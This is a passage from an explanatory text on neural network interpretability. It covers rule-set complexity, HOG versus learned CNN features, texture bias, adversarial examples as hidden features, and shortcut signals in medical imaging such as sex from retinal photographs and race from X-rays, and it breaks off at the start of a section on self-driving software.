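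Exact counts are possible only for very small networks. Serra and colleagues trained networks to recognize digits, ten for each way of dividing 22 hidden units between two layers. They represented each unit's state as 0 or 1 and used an optimization program to list every combination of states that some image could produce, each of which corresponds to one region. Counting took about 450,000 times as long for the slowest division, with 19 units in the first layer and 3 in the second, as for the fastest, with 1 and 21. Among networks with at least four units in each layer, those with more regions, and so more rules, tended to make fewer mistakes.

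A better algorithm is unlikely to make the computation fast. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. A fast method would also quickly count the solutions of every problem whose solutions are easy to check, which most computer scientists think is impossible. With two hidden layers, it is already hard in general to decide whether a network has more than one region. People who want a readable rule set from a large network therefore usually accept one that only approximates it.

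### The same decision in different words

A decision may need fewer rules than the network has regions, because neighbouring regions often give the same answer. The XOR network has three regions, but one rule gives its yes-or-no answer: if S lies between 0.5 and 1.5, answer yes, and otherwise no. That rule is short because it uses S. Rules written only in terms of the separate switches need two lines for XOR, and the difference becomes huge with more switches.

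Suppose a disease is likely when a patient has at least 10 of 20 signs. A single unit can detect this by giving each sign a weight of 1 and subtracting 9 from the total, so that it is on exactly when the patient has ten or more signs. The same decision needs 184,756 rules if the rules can test only individual signs and always conclude "yes", with "no" as the default. A rule that covers a patient with exactly ten signs must require all ten, because if it left one out it would also cover a patient with only the other nine. Each set of ten signs therefore needs its own rule, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten signs from 20. Writing rules for "no" instead, with "yes" as the default, still takes 167,960.

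MYCIN could have expressed this decision in 20 rules instead of 184,756, because it added up evidence. If each sign supports the disease with a strength of 0.023, MYCIN's formula gives a certainty of 0.19 for nine signs and 0.21 for ten, on either side of the program's cutoff of 0.2.

Parity, which is whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even, is even harder to express in rules about single switches. Suppose there are 20 switches. Flipping any one of them changes the answer, so a rule that left one out would cover settings with opposite answers. Each rule must therefore mention all 20 switches, and it covers only one setting. Half of the 1,048,576 possible settings have an odd number on, so writing "an odd number are on" as rules takes 524,288 of them, with 20 conditions each.

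A network can compute this parity with 20 hidden units by extending the XOR pattern. If S is now the total of all 20 switches, the output is

y = ReLU(S) − 2·ReLU(S − 1) + 2·ReLU(S − 2) − … − 2·ReLU(S − 19)

This zigzag function equals 1 when S is odd and 0 when S is even. A set of rules that can use S needs only ten lines, one for each odd number from 1 to 19.

| What the rules may mention | At least 10 of 20 | An odd number of 20 |
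|---|---|---|
| Single signs or switches | 184,756 rules | 524,288 rules |
| Their total | 1 rule | 10 rules |
| Their total, and whether a number is odd | 1 rule | 1 rule |

How a description can join its conditions matters as much as the features it uses. Serra and Ramalingam (2018), in *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks*, ran into this problem when estimating the number of regions without listing them all. Their method repeatedly discards about half of the activation patterns by keeping only those in which an odd (or even) number of some chosen units are on. The number of halvings before nothing is left indicates how many patterns there were. Their software could only use inequalities that must all hold at once, and each inequality can rule out just one unwanted combination. For 20 units that would again take 524,288 inequalities, even though each can weigh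 all the units together. The ten-line version is much shorter because its lines are joined by "or". Serra and Ramalingam used groups of only two to five units.

Whether a decision has a short logical description depends on which terms the description may use. A decision that takes a long list of rules to describe in terms of single switches can still have a five-word description in other terms. Similarly, a decision that takes a long list of rules about pixels may have a shorter description in other terms.

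The rules explain a network's decisions only if people can apply their terms without the network. Someone could invent the word "blick" for any picture that a certain network labels as a cat, and then describe the network perfectly with one rule: if the picture is blick, answer "cat". That explains nothing to a person who has no other way of telling which pictures are blick. People can, however, learn "odd" from a short definition and apply it without the network. For photographs, the obvious candidates are words like "ear", "fur" and "wheel", which people can apply by looking. But the earlier difficulty with faces returns, because somebody or something still has to work out from the pixels where the ears are.

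## Learned perception in place of hand-designed image features

Before deep learning, programs that looked for people or cars in photographs used a fixed procedure, written by programmers, to turn the pixels into a few thousand more useful numbers called features. The programmers did not try to define a leg or a wheel. A training algorithm used examples to choose a weight for each feature, and this final classifier was the only part of the program that was learned.

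### Counting edges by direction

*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (Dalal and Triggs, 2005) describes a well-known procedure of this kind, which decides whether a small window of a photograph contains a person.

1. For each pixel, subtract the brightness of the left neighbour from that of the right one, and the brightness of the neighbour above from that of the one below. If the neighbours are 40 and 100 across and 50 and 130 down, the differences are 60 and 80. Together they form an arrow of length 100, pointing about 53 degrees away from the horizontal. A long arrow means a sharp change in brightness, which usually means an edge.
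2. Divide the window into small cells, say 8 pixels by 8, and give each cell nine counters, one for every 20 degrees of direction. Each pixel adds the length of its arrow to the matching counter, so this pixel adds 100 to the counter for 40 to 60 degrees. The nine totals are the cell's histogram.
3. Group neighbouring cells into blocks, and divide the numbers in each block by their overall size.
4. Give all the numbers to a classifier, and train it on windows with and without people.

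These steps remove some of the variation that made faces hard to define. If stronger light doubles every brightness value, the differences double too, and the division in step 3 cancels the change. If an edge moves by a pixel within its cell, the histogram barely changes. Dalal and Triggs found by trial that plain subtraction was good enough and nine directions worked.

With overlapping blocks of two by two cells, a window of 64 by 128 pixels produces 3,780 numbers. A simple classifier then compares a weighted sum of these numbers with a threshold. Each number has a plain meaning, such as how much the brightness changes in a certain direction near the lower left corner. But nobody would recognize the weighted sum as a description of a person, so computer vision was already hard to interpret before deep learning, even though people had chosen all the features.

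### Training the features as well

The subtraction in step 1 is a very small filter. It multiplies the left neighbour by −1, the pixel itself by 0 and the right neighbour by 1, and adds the results. A convolutional network uses the same operation with larger filters, and training sets the numbers in them.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) presented the network now known as AlexNet, which made the method famous. Its first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so each filter has 363 weights. The network moves every filter across the image four pixels at a time, computes a weighted sum at each position and passes it through a ReLU, producing a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. Because the weights are the same at every position, a filter that detects a slanting edge in one part of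 the image can detect it in any other part.

After some layers, a step called pooling keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood of a map, so a feature's exact position matters less, much as it does inside a histogram cell. The next layer applies its own filters to the whole stack of maps, so it can respond to combinations of edges. AlexNet has five convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones, and the last gives a probability for each of 1,000 kinds of object.

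All the filters began as random noise. Gradient descent adjusted them together with the classifier, 60 million weights in all, over about 90 passes through 1.2 million labelled photographs. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards.

People still chose the number of layers, the filter sizes and the pooling. They also added shifted and mirrored copies of the training photographs, because these changes don't affect whether a photograph shows a cat. Without the copies, the network fitted its training photographs too closely and did worse on new ones. The designers built in general knowledge about images, such as the fact that nearby pixels belong together, but nothing specific to cats.

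### The 2012 contest

The ImageNet contest asked programs to name the main object in a photograph. A program could make five guesses, and it made an error if none was right. According to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the winning entry in 2012, which averaged the predictions of seven neural networks, had an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers trained on hand-designed features, had an error rate of 26.2%. A single network had an error rate of 18.2%, so averaging accounts for only a small part of the gap.

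In a prologue to a reprint of the paper, the three researchers recall that a leading conference had earlier rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a neural network offered no insight into how to design a vision system. At the time, most vision researchers assumed that people had to design such systems by hand, but they switched to deep networks within a year or two of the contest. By 2015 the error rate had fallen by a further factor of three, bringing it close to human performance on still images.

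This is better evidence for the writing claim than Hinton's remark about pedestrians, because it compares designed and learned features on the same photographs. It does not compare networks with if-then rules, since nobody entered a rule-based system and both leading entries used trained classifiers. The networks also needed far more labelled photographs and computing power than researchers had in the 1980s, when they first trained networks with several layers.

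### Edges first, then something harder to name

Most of the filters in AlexNet's first layer look like edges and stripes at various angles and widths when displayed as small pictures, and the rest look like blobs of colour. Training produced something close to what Dalal and Triggs had designed by hand.

The last hidden layer describes each photograph with 4,096 numbers. Krizhevsky and colleagues looked for photographs with similar numbers and found pictures of the same kind of thing, such as elephants in different poses, although their pixels had little in common. The numbers capture something useful about elephants, but it is not obvious what that something is.

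Researchers who study single units have found some detectors for curves and parts, but experiments on whole networks suggested that the outlines of objects mattered less than expected. The common assumption had been that the intermediate layers combine edges into parts, such as wheels and windows, and parts into whole objects, such as cars. A person might explain a car in the same way, so if networks worked like this, the words "ear", "fur" and "wheel" would be a good start on describing their decisions.

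### A cat with an elephant's skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Texture here means a pattern that looks much the same across a region, such as fur or skin. One picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. A standard network, ResNet-50, labelled it "Indian elephant" with a probability of 64%.

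The researchers made 1,280 such pictures from objects and textures that four well-known networks had all classified correctly on their own. People saw each picture for three tenths of a second and picked one of 16 categories. The researchers told them there was no right or wrong answer. The table gives shape matches as a share of all answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

| Who classified the pictures | Answers that followed shape |
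|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |
| ResNet-50, trained on repainted photographs | 81% |

The three later networks were more accurate than AlexNet on ordinary photographs, but they followed shape less often, so their higher accuracy had not made them more like people.

Part of the explanation is that ImageNet does not require a sense of shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ignored how they were arranged. Its five guesses still included the right label for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

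To make texture useless, the researchers then repainted every training photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. A lemur kept its outline, but brushstrokes replaced the texture of its fur. The patch network now scored 10.0%, while a full ResNet-50 scored 79.0%. That ResNet-50 also followed shape in 81% of its answers to the conflicting pictures (last row of the table). It handled most kinds of distortion better, but not blurring.

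Given a single guess, the network trained only on repainted photographs named 60.2% of ordinary ones correctly, compared with 76.1% for the standard version. Texture is good evidence of what a photograph contains, so a network that has to do without it loses accuracy. Training on both kinds and finishing with ordinary photographs raised the figure to 76.7%.

### Is it really texture?

A picture of a cat with elephant skin forces a network to choose between shape and texture, which photographs rarely do. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) avoids forcing this choice by suppressing one kind of information at a time and measuring how much accuracy falls. On this test, the networks depend mostly on local shape (short stretches of outline), and models trained on pictures together with text behave most like people.

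Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, disagrees and attributes the problem to the design of convolutional networks, which he or she argues more data will not fix. The full paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, applies both kinds of test to simple, tightly controlled pictures. When texture and overall shape conflict, standard convolutional networks still follow texture. Kayyam argues that apparent evidence for shape usually comes from networks responding to fragments of outline without registering how the fragments fit together.

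Both papers find that the networks rely on small, local pieces of the image, so they disagree less than their titles suggest. They differ over whether a short piece of outline counts as shape. It is harder to tell whether training can change this reliance on local pieces. ResNet-50's rise from 22% to 81% with no change in its design is strong evidence that training data matters a great deal. But Kayyam could answer that the repainted photographs only taught the network to use different fragments, and the 81% figure alone is not enough to tell whether that is true.

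Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, in *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations in Deep Neural Network Models*, report that newer models score closer to people on this measure, but they urge caution about the score because it leaves out wrong answers. Suppose a model gets the shape right in 4 pictures out of 100, the texture right in 1 and neither in the other 95. It scores 80%, the same as a model with 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers. Many tests also use only an object's outer outline. Baker, Cutler and colleagues (2026), in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, point out that inner contours, shading and shadows convey shape as well.

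### Patterns that people cannot see

Networks also use patterns that, unlike elephant skin, people cannot see. The first sign of this was the adversarial example, a photograph altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that such errors come from real regularities in the photographs, whereas many researchers had treated them as flaws in the networks.

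In a network that separates dogs from cats, let the label y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. A feature f gives each picture x a score, and positive scores suggest a dog. Ilyas and colleagues call the feature useful if y·f(x) is positive on average, so that the score's sign tends to match the label. A useful feature may or may not also be what they call robust, meaning that the average stays positive even after an opponent makes the most damaging small change allowed to each picture.

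Suppose that 10,000 particular pixels are each, on average, one step brighter in dog photographs than in cat photographs, on a scale of 256 steps. Each pixel also varies randomly by about 20 steps between photographs, independently of the others. One pixel is almost useless for telling dogs from cats, but averaging all 10,000 shrinks the random variation to 20/√10,000, or 0.2 steps. The average is typically half a step above the midpoint between the two groups for dogs and half a step below it for cats, so it gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. Darkening all those pixels in a dog photograph by one step, a change nobody could see, moves the average from half a step above the midpoint to half a step below it and changes the answer to "cat".

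To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues altered and relabelled a training set. For each photograph, say of a dog, they picked another label at random, say "cat", and changed the pixels very slightly until an existing network classified it as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", though a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

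The new network classified the unaltered test photographs with good accuracy. Its training pictures had almost no visible link to their labels, so it must have learned from the tiny changes made to those pictures. The patterns it learned must also occur in ordinary photographs, since the test photographs were unaltered.

In a harder version, the wrong labels followed a fixed scheme. For example, every dog was labeled a cat. A network that learned the visible features would then call ordinary dogs cats. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) stresses that networks could learn the invisible features even when the visible ones were misleading.

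In the reverse experiment, the researchers started with a network that was hard to fool because it had trained on deliberately altered pictures. They then built new training pictures that kept only the features this network used. Ordinary training on those pictures produced a network that was much harder to fool than usual and still fairly accurate. So the weakness had come at least partly from the photographs, not just from the training method.

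### How much the experiment proves

Not every adversarial example works through such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing about ordinary photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one network's weights. The title of the 2019 paper is therefore too sweeping, but the bugs do not undermine its main experiment, which requires only that some useful invisible patterns exist.

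People may also pick up more than the researchers assumed. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people looked at adversarial images and guessed which label a computer had given each one. They did much better than chance on most of the images. Some of the patterns may be faintly visible to people, although picking a label from a list is much easier than saying what the pattern is.

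Ilyas and colleagues also call these features brittle and "thus" incomprehensible to humans, but brittleness does not make a feature incomprehensible. The feature in the dog example is as brittle as any, yet one sentence describes it completely: add up these pixels and check whether the total is above the midpoint. People cannot see it, but they can understand it and could measure it with a simple program. The experiment gives strong evidence that networks use features nobody would have listed, but it does not show how long a description of those features would have to be.

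If a network's decision rests partly on patterns people can't see, an explanation that mentions only visible parts, such as ears and fur, will be easy to follow but incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that people who want explanations that are both meaningful and faithful have to change how they train the network, for example so that it relies less on such patterns.

### What image models get wrong in 2026

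Leading AI models now answer open-ended questions about pictures instead of choosing from 1,000 labels. They rarely fail outright on simple questions, so researchers have begun to measure how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with pictures. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

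The questions come in groups of four close variants. At least one model from a test panel had to get each question wrong at least once. Four people tried the first question in each group, with no tools beyond pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. The researchers kept the group only if at least three people got it right. The researchers then put every question to 18 models six times.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times. The five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%.

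Visual errors made up 73% of all wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31%, and miscounted objects for 23%. Partly hidden or overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, often caused errors. An AI model classified the errors, so the shares are approximate, but a second model put the share of visual errors at 72%.

More reasoning hardly helped with vision, since a model that has misread an image gains little from thinking longer about it. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42 percentage points for mathematical and step-by-step tasks, but by only 3 for vision.

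Models also show consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions that people find easy. In *StateSight* (2026), a set of spatial puzzles based on pictures, the most common kind of error was misreading or wrongly reconstructing the picture.

People also made mistakes on this test. On the first questions of the groups that Kelly and colleagues kept, a single person answered correctly 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. Nobody measured how consistently people would answer 16 times in a row. The researchers also chose questions that earlier models had got wrong, and AI had generated most of the pictures, so the error rates do not apply to everyday photographs.

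How easy a picture is for people appears to be a poor guide to whether a model will read it correctly. Before the researchers removed the harder questions, people did best on vision, with 84% correct, and worst on mathematical and step-by-step tasks, with 76%. The 18 models scored 83% on vision and 98% on mathematical and step-by-step tasks. The models answered only the smaller, final set, so the order of the categories can be compared but the scores can't. In that set, the models did slightly worse on questions that all four people had solved (89%) than on those that one person had missed (93%).

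## Medical images: accurate predictions from signs specialists cannot see

Anyone can check whether a photograph shows a dog or a cat, even if a network decides by patterns that people cannot see. In medicine, networks have given correct answers that specialists could not reach from the same image. Researchers have traced some of these answers to anatomy and others to how staff took the image, but some remain unexplained.

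### A patient's sex from a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors photograph the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, to look for disease. The picture shows a pale circle called the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with blood vessels branching out from it. The fovea, the small spot that gives us sharp vision, lies to one side of the disc. Doctors could not tell from such a picture whether the patient was a man or a woman.

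Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks at Google on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. They wanted to predict risk factors for heart disease, including age and sex. The networks estimated age with an average error of 3.26 years, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the average age. They predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 on two separate groups of new patients.

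The AUC ("area under the curve") measures how well a program's scores separate two groups. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen man's photograph gets a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If the scores for men and women form bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%. Some later papers wrongly describe it as an accuracy of 97%.

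Other groups found the signal too, though less strongly. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, doctors who wrote no code trained a network that reached an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on photographs from another hospital.

Poplin and colleagues looked for the signs behind the predictions using heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that seem to matter most to the answer. Three eye doctors examined 100 heatmaps for predictions of sex without knowing what the maps were meant to explain. They found the optic disc highlighted in 78% and the vessels in 71%. This narrows the search, but the relevant feature could still be the disc's size, colour or outline, or the vessels crossing it. The researchers made the heatmaps with smaller, less accurate networks, which may not have used the same features as the accurate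 ones.

### Putting names to the signal

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) report in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that eye doctors suggested explanations ranging from the thickness of the optic nerve to traces of mascara. They trained their own network to predict sex, which was 82.9% accurate, then moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score in 80% of 120 photographs. In that area, they found that the angle between certain vessels tended to be narrower in women.

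They also tested a genetic explanation. Women normally have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome, so they cannot have this patchwork. The network still classified 33 of their 36 photographs as female, so it did not depend on the patchwork.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a neural network to generate hypotheses, then tested them without the network.

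1. They trained a network on a few thousand photographs. It reached an AUC of 0.66 on one set of new photographs and 0.73 on another.
2. They made heatmaps, and altered photographs to make the network score them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From these pictures the researchers wrote down 14 possible differences between the sexes.
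3. They measured all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine differed significantly between men and women.
4. They measured those nine on another 400 photographs, and five held up.

Men had longer vessels in total, with more branches and more junctions. Vessels also covered more of the upper outer quarter of the retina in men, and the area around the optic disc was darker. These differences are small. In the last test, men averaged 351 branches and women 335, but individuals typically differed from the average for their sex by about 60. Given one man and one woman, someone who guessed that the person with more branches was the man would be right about 58% of the time. In the first 100 photographs, the average gap had been 50 branches, compared with 16 in the last test. When researchers test many guesses on few images, some guesses pass partly by luck, so the second test was essential.

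Other researchers started from what eye doctors already measure. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sum of 42 measurements, including vessel angles, the shape of the optic disc and the colour at nine spots. It identified sex with 80.4% accuracy among Japanese adults over 40. Women tended to have a more oval disc, vessels closer to the fovea and a greener tint around the disc. A similar method was 56.3% accurate for children aged eight and a half and 73.1% three years later, so some of the differences may develop with sex hormones.

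Yamashita and colleagues compare their 80.4% accuracy with a supposed 97% for the Google networks and conclude that their measurements may miss part of the difference. They probably do, but the networks' accuracy was about 91%, so the gap is smaller than they thought. The 42 measurements achieve roughly three quarters of the networks' improvement over guessing. Dieck and colleagues' network was only 2.5 points better than the measurements. These comparisons are rough because the studies used different patients.

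A formula that predicts sex almost as well as a network does not necessarily use the same features. Dieck and colleagues did not find the colour difference, and they suspect that preparing the photographs had evened out the colours. Their network still predicted sex, so other features must have been enough.

Some of the missing signal may be near the fovea. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, the network was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes at the second hospital but only 69.4% accurate on eyes with disease at the fovea. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion*, a 2026 study of normal eyes, finds that women's retinas are thinner in this central area, even after adjusting for eyeball length. Scans that show the retina in depth also carry more information about sex than photographs do. *Comparing code-free and bespoke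 deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* reports AUCs of 0.90 for such scans and 0.80 for photographs in the same study. However, nobody has shown that networks infer thickness from a flat photograph.

Much of this signal turned out to be ordinary anatomy that nobody had thought to compare between the sexes. The first network's success had led many people to treat the signal as impossible for humans to describe.

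### Can people learn to see it?

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could use their findings. They showed 100 pairs of retinal photographs, each with one from a man and one from a woman, to 26 eye doctors and 31 people with no experience of such images, and asked which photograph was the man's. The eye doctors were right 51.6% of the time and the others 52.0%, no better than guessing.

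Everyone then had about 15 minutes of training. They saw a short presentation on the differences, such as the darker area around a man's optic disc, then practiced on 50 pairs and were shown the right answer each time. On a second test, the eye doctors scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

The AUC describes this same task of choosing from a pair, so we can compare people's scores with the networks'. People scored close to the small network that had inspired the lesson (0.66 to 0.73) and far below Google's (0.97). But everyone received both the presentation and the practice, so it is unclear how much the named features helped. People may have picked up other signs from seeing the right answers.

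Years of looking at retinas gave the eye doctors no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with a study of sorting day-old chicks by sex, a skill that was thought to take long experience. Novices did as well as professionals after learning a simple distinguishing feature.

A feature can be clearly described and still be hard to see. Dieck and colleagues put a tutorial on vessel angles online, with 50 practice photographs and a test of 50 more. The 210 people who finished averaged 54%, and the best reached about 70%. Software can measure an angle exactly or count 351 branches, but people have to judge by eye, and the measurements for the two sexes overlap a great deal.

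Researchers have begun to use the signal to study disease. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) describes networks trained to recognize sex in eyes damaged by diabetes, to look for differences in how the disease affects men and women. Yamashita and colleagues found that women with high blood pressure or diabetes had slightly more "feminine" retinas by their formula. But when they analysed sex, age, smoking and both illnesses together, only sex was significant.

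### Race from X-rays

Researchers have had less success explaining how networks predict race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Black, white or Asian. On chest X-rays from three large American collections, the AUC for Black patients was between 0.98 and 0.99. Networks trained on one collection scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the others, depending on the racial group. Networks could also predict race from chest CT scans and X-rays of the hand and neck, and somewhat less accurately from mammograms.

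Radiologists generally assume that nobody can tell a patient's race from a medical image. Gichoya and colleagues did not test radiologists, but *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) compared them with a leading chest X-ray model and found that the model predicted patients' race much better than they did.

Gichoya and colleagues first checked whether a known difference between the groups explained the result. They trained simple models on each candidate difference, without the images, and retrained networks on altered images or selected patients.

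| What the model could use | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Recorded diseases | At most 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and build together | 0.65 |
| Chest X-rays with the brightest areas dimmed, to hide bone density | About 0.95 |
| Chest X-rays, after training on groups with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |

None of these known differences comes close to explaining the networks' performance. But equalizing disease lowered the AUC considerably, so disease may play a larger part than the recorded diagnoses suggest. However, researchers often equalize groups by discarding images, and a smaller training set could also have lowered the AUC.

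### Filters and crops

To find out what kind of detail in the X-rays mattered, the researchers then filtered the images to different degrees and trained new networks on the results. They used low-pass filters, which remove fine detail and leave broad areas of light and dark, and high-pass filters, which leave only fine texture and sharp edges.

With the low-pass filter, performance stayed high until the images were badly blurred. With the high-pass filter, it stayed high even when radiologists could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Shrinking the images to 160 by 160 pixels left the AUC above 0.95, and even images of four by four pixels gave results better than chance. Because the researchers trained new networks for the filtered images, these tests show that both coarse and fine detail contain information about race, but not which kind the original networks used.

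For the cropping tests, the researchers divided each chest X-ray into nine equal squares. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, give the results for telling white patients from the rest. Blanking out any one square left the AUC at 0.90 or 0.91. Networks that saw only one square scored as follows, with each number in the position of its square:

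| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Middle | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Bottom | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Gichoya and colleagues conclude that they could not isolate any feature responsible for the predictions. The signal could still have a simple description, because a very simple signal spread across the image could give similar results. In the earlier example of 10,000 pixels that are each slightly brighter in dog photographs, removing a ninth of the pixels leaves the accuracy above 99%, and keeping only a ninth still gives about 80%. A slight difference in overall contrast would also remain after cropping and be present in both coarse and fine detail.

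Some later work points in that direction. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) discarded the anatomy and kept only a count of the pixels in each shade of grey. These counts predicted race better than chance. They could reflect the patient's body, the X-ray machine or the software that processed the image.

William Lotter showed in 2024 that the settings used to take and process chest X-rays influence predictions of race, which explains part of the result. For example, hospital staff often X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, and these images look different from X-rays of standing patients. If one group of patients has more bedside X-rays than another, a network can use that difference without detecting anything about the patients' bodies.

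Settings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks on images from a single hospital or type of equipment and still got good results, and networks also worked at hospitals they had not been trained on. These results rule out the quirks of one hospital as the only cause, but not practices that many American hospitals share.

The signal is still partly unexplained, and there may be no single sign to find. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category and note that genetic variation is greater within races than between them. Self-reported race can be associated with ancestry, illness, living conditions and medical care, each of which might leave a slight trace in an X-ray.

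The signal matters for diagnosis because networks can learn it without being trained to. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained only to detect disease, kept its hidden layers fixed and trained a new last layer to predict race. It reached an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. This shows that the hidden layers carried information about race, but not that the network's diagnoses depended on it. In *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Trafton reports later MIT research suggesting that networks use race, sex and age as shortcuts in diagnosis. In the 2025 comparison with radiologists, the chest X-ray model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and the gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'.

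### Beer, beans and the X-ray machine

Brandon Hill and colleagues at Dartmouth Health chose to predict habits that a knee X-ray should not reveal. According to Medical Independent (2025), they trained a standard image network to predict which patients avoided beer or refried beans. It reached an AUC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The researchers attribute such results to confounding variables, such as differences in X-ray equipment, that are linked to both the image and the answer. Healthcare in Europe quotes Hill as saying that the network could even learn the year an X-ray was taken.

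A made-up example shows how little this requires. Suppose two clinics of equal size use different X-ray machines, and 70% of patients avoid beer at the first clinic and 30% at the second. A network that recognizes only the machine gives every patient at the first clinic a higher score for "avoids beer" than patients at the second. Now suppose we pick one patient who avoids beer and one who drinks it.

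- In 49% of such pairs, the one who avoids beer comes from the first clinic and the drinker from the second, so the network ranks them correctly.
- In 42%, both come from the same clinic, and the network can only guess.
- In the other 9%, it ranks them the wrong way round.

Counting half of the guesses as correct gives an AUC of 0.70, close to the real result for beer, even though the network has learned nothing about knees or drinking. Within either clinic, it would do no better than chance. So it matters that race predictions held up within a single hospital.

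Some of the real network's success might still come from the knee itself. Men and women differ in both bone size and drinking habits, so a network could predict beer drinking partly by recognizing sex from the bones. Whether or not it does, the prediction would not be evidence that beer changes the knee.

A heatmap might not reveal the problem. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) notes that the network for refried beans also came with heatmaps, which were spurious. A map that highlights a plausible part of the body is therefore weak evidence that a network has found something medical. The retinal findings are better supported because researchers measured the proposed features separately in new patients.

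Shortcuts also affect predictions that make medical sense. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) lists several documented cases. Some networks recognize a collapsed lung by the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it, so they may miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. In another case, the scanner's identity perfectly predicted hip fracture labels.

It is more informative to change one thing in an image and see how the answer changes. *RoentMod* (2026) presents a program that adds signs of a chosen disease to a healthy chest X-ray. When existing networks were given the altered images, they also predicted higher probabilities of diseases that had not been added. Some of these diseases often occur together, so the networks were probably relying on signs that the diseases share or on which diseases had occurred together in training.

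Retinal photographs can have similar problems. *Interpretable Fundus Image Classification via Ring-Based Retinal Vasculature Features* (2026) reports that pretrained image networks performed differently when all photographs were given the same field of view and position. The paper's alternative method divides the retina into rings around the optic disc and measures the shape and colour of the vessels in each. It classified disease well on several public collections, and readers could see which measurements and rings had contributed. But another program first has to trace the vessels, and mistakes in tracing fine vessels can affect the classification.

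## Driving software that is trained instead of written

A self-driving car has to recognize a cyclist and then decide whether to wait or overtake, whereas a network that reads X-rays leaves the decision to a doctor. For years, engineers trained networks to recognize what was on the road but wrote the rules for deciding what to do by hand. Some companies now train networks to do both.

### Planning by rules and penalties

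In the older, modular design, separate programs do separate jobs and pass on results that people can read.

1. Detection finds the cars, people, lanes and signals nearby, usually with a trained network.
2. Prediction estimates where the other road users will be over the next few seconds.
3. Planning chooses a path and a speed.
4. Control turns the path into steering, acceleration and braking.

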